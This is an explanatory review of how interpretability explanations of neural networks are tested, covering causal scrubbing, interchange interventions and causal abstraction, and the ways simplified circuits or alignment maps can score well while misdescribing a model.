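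The test of the nesting claim was much harsher. The claim is that the nesting head uses a separate piece of evidence at each position in the string, so the algorithm took each piece from a different string, up to 40 in all. The head responds to any sign of failure, so a stray sign from one of these strings is enough to make it classify a balanced string as unbalanced. The first version of the claim recovered 77%. The score rose to 84% when the researchers adjusted the claim to allow for the first-layer head also paying some attention to earlier brackets.

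A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" would recover a higher percentage of the loss than the complete explanation does. The program's average loss is 0.573, and the model's loss with shuffled answers is 4.30, so the program would recover 87%. The complete explanation has a loss of 1.22 and recovers only 72%.

The researchers acknowledged this but still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's high confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and they expected that rescaling its outputs would make it beat the constant guess comfortably. One of their results gives this some support. In a variant of the experiment on the count heads, the scrubbed model's loss was 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess's, but it classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

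### Induction heads

The researchers also studied a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Some heads in such models appear to continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an *induction head* attends to the token that followed it before, "ley", and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

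An attention head forms a *query* for the current token and compares it with a *key* for each token so far. It then copies a *value* from the tokens whose keys match. On the simple account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so the earlier "ley" carries the mark "after urs". In the second layer, the induction head's query for the new "urs" matches that mark, and the head copies "ley". On this account, the query and the value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the first-layer head.

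The researchers tested the account at positions in ordinary web text where the last token was one for which this kind of copying tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160. When the induction heads received unrelated text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages for induction are the share of this 0.053 gap that an explanation recovers, so 0% means something different here than for the bracket checker.

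The simple account recovered 35% with all the swaps made together. When tested separately, its claim about values recovered 90%, its claim about keys 79% and its claim about queries 51%. These separate tests alone would have given a much more favourable impression of the account.

| Version of the account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 62% |
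| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Treat three first-layer heads as if they always looked at the current token | 86% |
| Add special cases for the head that marks the previous token | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from letting more information reach the induction heads. Other first-layer heads alter each token's representation in a regular way, and the induction heads rely on this. Matching on several tokens also makes sense, since a repeated "D", "urs" is better evidence of a repeated name than "urs" alone. The change that brought the score to 86% dealt with three heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Every copy gives a first-layer head the same information, so the result is much the same as if the head attended only to the current token. The last row covers cases such as quotation marks, "a" and "an", where the head that normally attends to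 the previous token behaves differently.

The researchers also tried leaving those three heads and the previous-token head entirely untouched, which recovered 91%. They preferred the 86% version because it specifies more of what the heads do. That version scored higher than the simple account's 35%, but it was longer and less tidy, and the researchers did not regard it as fully understandable to people. The scores also depend on which text positions are included, and were lower over all tokens.

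### How a false explanation can score well

A low score is evidence that an explanation is missing something, but a high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 hypotheses about that order. Causal scrubbing worked well in this test. The correct hypothesis and its equivalents had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew as hypotheses got more of the steps wrong.

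They then built cases in which errors cancel out. In one, the input is a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1. The program should return the sum of the list but always returns 2 too many, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. For the list (3, 5, 1, 1), the sum is 10 and the program answers 12. Causal scrubbing may replace the final 1 with −1, which makes the answer correct. For (3, 5, 1, −1), the reverse swap raises the error from 2 to 4. Half of all swaps leave the last number unchanged, and the rest lower and raise the error equally often. The average error is therefore still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

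Counterfactual coverage reveals the problem, because the scrubbed program gives the same answer as the original on only half of the queries. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average, and note that cancellation is more likely when the model itself makes many errors.

The researchers who designed causal scrubbing used averages because some of a model's behaviour is effectively noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to account for the noise too. Even a network with random weights would then need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting. One reader of *Practical Pitfalls* objected that apparent noise can matter later. A leftover mechanism that has no net effect on the test data might ruin the model's performance on other data, and checking only the average would not reveal it.

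Rare exceptions cause a related problem. Suppose someone uses causal scrubbing to test the hypothesis that only the $40,000 threshold matters in the invented loan model. The algorithm swaps each applicant for a random applicant on the same side of the threshold. The decision changes only if exactly one of the two has the code 7Q, which happens in about 2 of every 10,000 swaps, so the exception hardly affects the average.

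The method can also test only those swaps for which the data contain suitable inputs. If only one applicant in the data has the code 7Q, and the hypothesis allows swaps only between applicants with the same code, that applicant can only be swapped with itself, which changes nothing regardless of what the model does with the code. A reader suggested also testing changes that should alter the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. One of the researchers thought this might be a good idea but warned that such changes could take the model so far from its normal conditions that even a correct explanation would fail.

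For the same reason, causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If all applicants with 7Q, and no others, live in one town, then claiming that the model reads the code allows the same swaps as claiming that it reads the town. The two claims get the same score, but they make opposite predictions about an applicant with 7Q who moves away.

The method is also limited by how finely the surrogate divides the computation. If one node stands for "sorts the list", the method cannot distinguish between sorting procedures, since they all give the same result. Dividing the node into the steps of one procedure would let researchers test whether the model uses that procedure.

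Some parts of a model lower its performance, for instance by suppressing a correct answer. If the hypothesis omits such a part, the swaps disable it and the scrubbed model performs better. This improvement can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits a useful part.

In an extreme constructed example, a model must guess a bit that it cannot compute, or answer "I don't know" for zero points. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model does best by guessing only in easy rounds, which earns it an average of 0.25 points. Suppose someone falsely hypothesizes that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, the algorithm looks for another round in which the model supposedly gives the same correct answer. Half the time it finds an easy round in which the model happened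 to guess that bit, and copies the guess. The scrubbed model is therefore right in half of the hard rounds and wrong in none. Its average rises to about 2.6 points because the false hypothesis gives it information that the original model never had.

In a milder case with the bracket checker, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers made their first nesting claim more specific, although a more specific claim should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because they had split the evidence at each position into pieces and taken the pieces from different strings, which diluted the stray signs of failure that had been interfering with the nesting head. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

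### Letting an adversary add detail

As a remedy, the researchers proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific about what matters. The adversary writes a second hypothesis, and the combined one permits a swap only if both do. If the score then changes considerably, the original explanation left out something important. In the bracket example, the adversary could require all the evidence at one position to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%.

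The proposal has an unsolved technical problem. Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher may rewrite the model in any equivalent form, for example by splitting a head's output into a predicted part and a remainder. If the adversary's hypothesis needs a different form, there may be no way to combine the two. The researchers also doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They regard a good score as support for a hypothesis, not mathematical proof of it, because later evidence may overturn the conclusion.

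Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later suggested a simpler formulation that tests a hypothesis with whichever permitted set of swaps makes it look worst. Scheurer and colleagues replied that this would avoid the problem in their main examples, where false hypotheses pass, but that the worst result might be less informative than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is. Later work on circuits has used worst-case tests of this kind.

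### The dispute over what the percentages mean

In a comment under Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. The induction and bracket experiments gave "numbers like 20% and 50%", and he could not say whether they meant that the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He would have been sympathetic to the view that the explanations were basically correct if the scores had been around 95%. Given the actual scores, he thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for use in AI safety or nearly useless.

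The 20% and 50% figures do not match the published results. The closest published figures are 35% for the simple account of induction and 72% for the complete account of the bracket checker. The revised account of induction reached 86% or more. A stricter definition of induction may explain the 20%. In Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue, the participants estimated that a program that did only strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss, and one of them called this consistent with the causal scrubbing results. Measuring over all tokens would also lower the induction score. Neither point explains the 50% for the bracket checker.

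Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. For example, an explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the model, or distinguish cases in which the model reaches its answer by different mechanisms. Researchers could still use the causal scrubbing score to guide their search for explanations, but they would judge the results by success on such tasks. They would also not have to choose a passing percentage in advance.

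Nanda worried from the start that causal scrubbing set too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit. Shlegeris answered that the method only works out a prediction that the hypothesis already makes. If someone claims that certain swaps won't harm the model's performance, and they do, the claim is false as stated. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have fully explained the model's behaviour on a task. It is less convincing against a more modest claim, such as that a head often does induction, because a researcher has to turn that into a precise claim about swaps before the algorithm can test it.

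In the dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt, another of the causal scrubbing researchers, suggested that explanations of large language models might need to recover about 99% of performance. Simple statistics about which words follow which account for most of the reduction in loss. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, losing 2% of GPT-4's performance on web text would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% could therefore miss everything that made the newer model more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

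Nanda found the comparison compelling but doubted the conclusion. He argued that the two models may differ mainly in a few places where the better one succeeds and the other fails, and that researchers could study those places directly. He also expected models to contain so many small, interacting rules of thumb that 99% would be out of reach, and thought that explaining an important part could still be useful. His example of progress was a head in the small language model GPT-2 that mainly suppresses repetition of earlier words. One explanation of that head recovered 77% of its effect on ordinary text, and a more specific one recovered 30% to 40%. The Redwood side considered this still far from a complete explanation.

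Reviewing the work in January 2024, Shlegeris still called the score the most reasonable measure of its kind by a wide margin. He considered the work's main contribution negative, because the team had given up interpretability research partly because of the low scores. He no longer expected anyone to produce very faithful, understandable explanations of models beyond toy examples. Lawrence Chan, the first-listed author, agreed that the work was a solid contribution and the measure reasonable, but said other researchers had built on it or used it more than Shlegeris suggested.

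Nanda also lowered his expectations, though he stayed in the field. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, and described it as one useful tool among many for making them safe.

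## Causal abstraction and the prediction of changes inside the model

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged. But an explanation of how a model works should also predict what the model will do when a swap changes something important. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested such predictions in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The surrogate is a small algorithm, and the researcher matches each of its intermediate values, such as a running total, to a place inside the model. The researcher then copies the contents of that place from one run of the model into another, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same answer. If the answers always match, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the model.

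### Swapping one value in a sum

A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately, and then adds the two results. Suppose the researcher thinks that an internal value called L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. One test of this goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the *base* input (1, 3, 5). The first sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
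2. Run it on the *source* input (4, 5, 6). The first sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on the base again, but set the first sum to 9. The answer is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite L3 with its value from the source. The hypothesis passes if the network also answers 14.

Other hypotheses about L3 predict different answers. If L3 held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. If it held the total, the swap would give 15, and if the network ignored L3, the answer would stay at 9. These hypotheses predict the same answers on ordinary inputs, so only the swap can distinguish them.

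A swap of this kind is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = Pr over b, s ( M(b, with the matched place copied from s) = A(b, with the variable copied from s) )

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, M is the model and A is the algorithm. IIA is almost literally a measure of counterfactual coverage, and it comes closer than any other common measure, because each query is about what the model would have answered if one internal value had been different.

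Some swaps are easy to predict because they don't change the answer. If the base and source have the same first sum, a swap will pass even at a place the network ignores. Geiger and colleagues therefore called a swap "impactful" only if it changes the algorithm's answer. IIA usually includes the other swaps too, so readers need to know what score a meaningless alignment would get.

### What scrubbing tests and interchange interventions don't

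An interchange test requires an algorithm that produces answers, which can be wrong. A researcher therefore can't pass the test just by claiming that everything in the model matters, as they can with scrubbing. IIA also checks each swap separately, so errors can't cancel out as they can in scrubbing's average loss.

Scrubbing is a stricter test of what an explanation leaves out, because it also swaps the parts that supposedly make no difference. An interchange intervention changes only the matched place and lets the rest of the model run normally on the base input, so an algorithm can get a high IIA while describing only a small part of the mechanism.

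### The largest set without a failure

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues scored a hypothesis differently, by the size of the largest set of inputs on which it held perfectly. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesised algorithm worked out how matching phrases in the two sentences were related and combined the results. For each model, the researchers took 1,000 examples that it classified correctly and tried every ordered pair as base and source, which made a million swaps for each place they tested. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other.

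They found sizeable groups at almost every step of the algorithm for BERT, which they had trained on the task. The groups were much smaller for an older kind of network, which scored only 46% on the task to BERT's 88%. The swaps were also more selective than classifiers trained to read information from BERT's internal values. The classifiers could identify the relation between two phrases at nearly every place tested, but only a few of these places affected the answer in the predicted way when their values were swapped.

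This score can differ greatly from IIA. Suppose that 90% of swaps among 1,000 examples succeed. If every failure involves at least one of the same 50 examples, the other 950 form a perfect group, which gives the researcher a declared domain containing 95% of the examples. If the failures are scattered at random, the largest perfect group has only about 40 members. IIA is 90% in both cases. However, researchers choose the group after seeing the results, so they still need a rule for deciding which new inputs belong to it.

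### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied interchange interventions to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers kept the two amounts between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Their main results apply to this declared domain.

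They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The algorithms give the same answers to ordinary prompts but can give different answers after a swap. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $2 and $7 and a price of $1, and the source has bounds of $3 and $8 and a price of $9. The answer to both is "no". If Alpaca separately checks whether the price is above the lower bound, copying the result of that check from the source should change the base answer to "yes", since $1 is also below $7. If Alpaca instead stores the two bounds as a unit, copying them gives bounds of $3 and $8, and the answer for $1 is still "no".

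To make such a swap, Wu and colleagues had to find where Alpaca stores the value. Each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a yes/no value may be spread across many of them. They extended *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation, a change of coordinates that mixes the numbers without losing information. The tester rotates the lists from both runs, copies some of the new coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and lets the model continue. Training adjusts the rotation so that the model's answers after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The extended method also learns how many coordinates to copy. In successful cases, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

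| Algorithm | Intermediate value copied | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds together | 72% | about 60% |

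The training searches for an alignment that makes the hypothesis succeed, and the table gives the best result over all tested layers and token positions, so high scores are weaker evidence than they would be for an alignment chosen in advance. But the mid-point and bracket algorithms had the same advantage and beat a random rotation by only 10 to 12 points, while the boundary algorithms beat it by 36 to 40. This comparison is better evidence for the boundary checks than the 90% score alone.

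None of the algorithms explains Alpaca's mistakes. Each always gives the right answer, so it agrees with Alpaca on only 85% of unaltered prompts. IIA can exceed this figure because a swap sometimes puts Alpaca in a state from which it answers correctly. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The algorithm with both boundaries disagreed with Alpaca on all of these before any swap, yet it predicted up to 71% of the answers after swaps. The researchers suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. Even if they are right, this doesn't help anyone predict which prompts Alpaca will get wrong.

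### Changed prompts and a random model

A learned alignment might work only on the kind of prompt used to find it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one for the left-boundary algorithm on prompts with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it, without retraining, on bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 94% on the original bounds and 95% on the new ones. They also tested the alignment for both boundaries with irrelevant text in front of the instruction, and with "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No". Its IIA was 83% in both tests, compared with 86% on the original prompts.

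As a control, they applied the method to a LLaMA model with random weights, which got almost every answer wrong. Depending on the token, the best alignments scored between 0% and 69%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The researchers also found an alignment that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But IIA fell to 0% on every test with changed prompts. The tests with changed prompts are therefore stronger evidence for Alpaca than the original score.

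Even a perfect score would not show that the algorithm is the only correct description, as *Interpretability at Scale* acknowledges. For example, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, reports a perfect alignment between part of a network and a variable for whether one word entails another. But that part of the network could be split into smaller parts that represented the identities of the individual words. The network may therefore have stored the two words and computed their relation later.

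### An alignment that does the work itself

A rotation is a fairly limited way to translate between a model's internal values and an algorithm's variables. More flexible translations can make a model appear to use an algorithm it doesn't use. A small example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how.

A device receives four bits and must answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Inside the device, part D1 stores the result of the first check, but nothing uses it. Part D2 computes the answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D2.

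Now define the result of the second check as "yes" if D1 and D2 are equal and "no" if they differ. This definition always gives the correct value and passes every swap. To change the first check from "yes" to "no" while keeping the second as it is, a tester must change D2 along with D1 to preserve the relation between them. The output then flips, as the two-check algorithm predicts, but D1 seems to affect the answer only because the translation also changes D2.

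*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where the model represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is very general. If the translation, or *alignment map*, can be any reversible function applied to each layer, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The result covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. The proof assumes that:

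- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- at every layer, some setting of the internal values produces each possible answer;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The most important assumption is that a layer's values identify the input. The map can then work out the algorithm's variables from those values, even if the network never does. After a swap, it can set the internal values to ones that make the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for current networks, but acknowledge that some settings violate them.

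The proof shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and tested them on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the person who receives something in a sentence, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Even with random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the practical problem extends beyond the networks covered by the proof.

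IIA depended heavily on the complexity of the map. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost 100% from before the first step to the end of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The score of a linear map (here, a rotation or reflection) rose roughly in line with the model's ability. A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how powerful the map was.

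### Restricting the map or testing it elsewhere

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca. The proof then no longer applies, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps more closely reflect what the model has learned. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise examining how the score changes with the map's complexity.

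The other reply is to test how well the alignment generalises. Sutter and colleagues did this in an additional experiment that used different names in the training and test sentences, and IIA was low on the new names. This fits with the random LLaMA model's failure on changed prompts. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue in their 2025 essay that researchers should study these questions together with generalisation and prediction.

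The test inputs have to differ in kind from the inputs used to fit the map. The maps that scored perfectly on random Pythia models also did so on sentences held out from training, so an ordinary test set would not have ruled them out. A useful report of IIA would therefore include how flexible the map was, which inputs were used to fit it, and how the test inputs differed.

### Illusions with simple maps

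Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activations along a direction from one input to another can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, but through a normally dormant pathway. This happens when the copied direction combines one that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but normally doesn't vary with the input. Because the two are combined, a difference along the first changes the activation along the second, which changes the output. They called this an "interpretability illusion", but did not conclude that swapping such directions is useless, and explored what further evidence would show that a direction is faithful.

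Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. A feature that a model uses may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an unused component doesn't make an explanation false. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments. The reply gives a good reason not to reject every such alignment, but researchers still need a way to identify the misleading ones.

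*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), by some of the researchers behind the proof about unrestricted maps, showed that linear maps can connect two features that a model uses for unrelated purposes. The researchers tested an absurd rule in which a noun's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A competent model has no such rule, but it can tell "man" from "woman" and has an internal direction that changes "is" to "are". In the language model Pythia-1B, a rotation alone linked these two features only partly. When the researchers also allowed a free linear transformation of just two coordinates, swapping in the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb.

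The same thing happened with a plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. If a model stores this carry, replacing it with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for the carry in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and failed to find it. The swaps worked with the slightly more flexible map, which would normally count as finding the carry.

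Sutter and colleagues then removed the two coordinates that the map had found. Accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed the two mapped coordinates to add, although other parts might have compensated for their loss. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the map had found the model's own way of carrying. They conclude that correct predictions under swaps are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Llama may still store a carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps can't find.

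## Simplified models of bracket matching that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a model's internal values before they interpret them. They might reduce each token's list of numbers to the two or three directions along which the lists vary most, graph the result, and try to infer the model's algorithm from the plot. This assumes that the discarded directions matter little. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested the assumption by running the simplified model and comparing its answers with the original's, first on familiar kinds of input and then on new ones.

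### A language made of brackets

The main task uses strings with 20 types of bracket, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, "([])[]" is valid. The *depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open, so in this string it runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. The training strings never go deeper than 10.

This model predicts the next bracket, whereas Redwood Research's bracket checker classified whole strings as balanced or unbalanced. After "([]", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". The researchers scored the model on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

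A string's *structure* is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "([])[]" and "{()}()" have the same structure. The researchers trained the model on 200,000 strings and built four test sets of 20,000 strings each.

| Test set | What is new | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 brackets | The structure | Nearly 100% |
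| Unseen structures, over 32 brackets | The structure, and greater length than in the seen set | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting at least 10 deep, from a language that allows 20 | About 75% |

Long structures rarely repeat, so the strings with seen structures are all short. The researchers therefore split the unseen structures by length to check whether length alone explains a drop in agreement.

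The model is tiny, with two layers, one attention head per layer and 32 numbers per token. Its first layer appears to compute the depth at each position. The second layer's head then searches for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]" the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the model predicts ")". People had earlier written a similar algorithm for transformers by hand.

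### Three simplifications of one attention head

All three surrogates change only the second layer's head and leave the rest of the model intact. The head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. If v₁ to v₃₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the match between a query q and a key k is:

score = q · k = Σ (q · v_r)(k · v_r), summed over r = 1 to 32

- Projection keeps only the first few terms of the sum. The researchers chose the directions by collecting queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and ordering the directions by how much of the data each accounts for.
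- Clustering sorts the same queries and keys into groups, then replaces each new one with the centre of the nearest group.
- Single-position attention leaves the scores alone, but gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. It needs no data.

The researchers used two measures of agreement. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two heads' attention patterns, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence:

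JSD(p, s) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(s ‖ m), where m = ½(p + s)

p and s are the shares of attention that the original head and the simplified head, respectively, give to each position. The other measure is the share of cases in which the model and the surrogate predict the same bracket. This is counterfactual coverage with plain strings as the test cases.

### Agreement on familiar and new strings

With only four of the 32 directions, the projected surrogate matched the model's predictions almost 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the model's. The model is almost always right on those strings, so nearly every disagreement is a mistake by the surrogate. Clustering produced the same pattern, and both methods also did worse on unseen depths than on seen structures.

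Single-position attention matched the model closely on both seen and unseen structures, but not on unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the model, especially on the deepest strings.

The projection result goes against a common intuition that simpler models generalise better. Someone who treats the four-direction surrogate as an explanation would expect the model to fail on unseen structures that it handles well. If they relied on single-position attention instead, they would expect the model to succeed on some deep strings where it fails. A test on seen structures would not have revealed either error.

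### What each simplification discarded

Each bracket changes the depth by one, so a position's depth is odd or even according to whether the position is odd or even. The model represents this distinction prominently, and projection preserves it, but projection blurs the difference between two odd depths or two even depths. On unseen structures, the simplified heads usually attended to a position too early in the string, and were off by an even number of positions.

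The researchers also examined an eight-direction surrogate on the unseen-depth strings. At shallow depths, both the surrogate and the model sometimes attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, so the surrogate helps explain some of the model's mistakes on familiar depths. Their error patterns diverged beyond depth 10, and the surrogate performed poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the model often succeeded.

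Clustering the queries and keys loses similar detail. With 16 groups of each, most groups contained brackets of a single depth, but for some query groups the closest key group also contained brackets two levels away in depth.

Single-position attention discards the attention the head gives to other brackets. Suppose the head gives 40% of its attention to the correct "(" and 20% to each of three "[" brackets. It then passes on a blend in which "[" outweighs "(", and the model may wrongly predict "]". The surrogate passes on only "(" and gets the answer right. Friedman and colleagues found evidence for this kind of failure at unseen depths, where the model could be wrong even when the correct bracket got the most attention.

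They suggest two reasons why projection and clustering fail on new strings. One is that the 1,000 strings used to fit them had no depth above 10, so any directions the model uses mainly for greater depths would have looked unimportant. If so, fitting them to a wider range of strings should help. The other is that a feature can matter for generalisation while accounting for little of the variation in a model's internal values, and a method that keeps the largest variations would drop it even with suitable data. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that researchers may struggle to detect such features unless they already know what to look for, which suggests the second problem is harder to fix.

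### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test with larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. These models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The new inputs were more deeply nested Java functions and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same for characters the model had originally predicted correctly.

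Agreement was consistently lower for the unseen languages than for Java, but it did not drop discernibly for deeper Java functions. The researchers suggest that in real code, unlike in random bracket strings, the surrounding text also helps indicate which bracket comes next, so a less precise head harms the prediction less.

The gap between Java and the other languages also depended on the type of character. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 directions cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. That head appears to be an induction head, the kind that continues repeated text.

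These figures leave out characters the model got wrong. Agreement on those was lower overall, but the gap between familiar and new inputs was generally smaller.

New inputs don't always cause a gap. The researchers also trained models to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. When the test used the verb "jump" in combinations absent from training, the surrogates matched the model as well as before. Earlier work found that models which generalise well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs probably work for "jump" too. Longer instructions produced a small but consistent gap.

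### A circuit that outperforms the model

A surrogate can also do better than the model because of how researchers test it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The accepted account is that the circuit finds the names, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the remaining name.

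Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names appear twice and the account predicts failure. A longer version mentions Mary three times. They scored the model and the circuit by the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's.

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
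| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A score of 1.23 corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of "Mary", and 3.17 to odds of about 24 to 1. The verbal account and the circuit both stand in for the model here. The account underestimates the model, predicting that it will fail when it usually succeeds, while the circuit overestimates it, favouring the answer much more strongly than the model does.

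The circuit's advantage comes from mean ablation. The heads that detect repeated names normally receive information about every name, but the test keeps only the path from the second "John" to those heads. They can then flag only John as repeated, which always leads to the right answer. In the full model, one of the later heads that suppress repeated names splits its attention between John and Mary. As with single-position attention, the simplification removed a competing signal that makes the real model less reliable.

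A circuit can also outscore the full model on ordinary prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for the same task that scored 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model, and the original circuit scored higher still. That test used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, which may be why the original circuit scored above the model there but below it in the table. A ratio above 1 is also a failure of fidelity, and a tester who looks only for lost performance will miss it.

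### Predicting behaviour on new inputs from familiar ones

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both conditions, so a model could learn to count brackets or to check the nesting. Every model scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, so any two models agreed on at least 98% of them. But on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested, some models accepted almost all and others almost none. A few relied mostly on the first bracket, a shortcut that had no visible effect on their results for strings like those in training.

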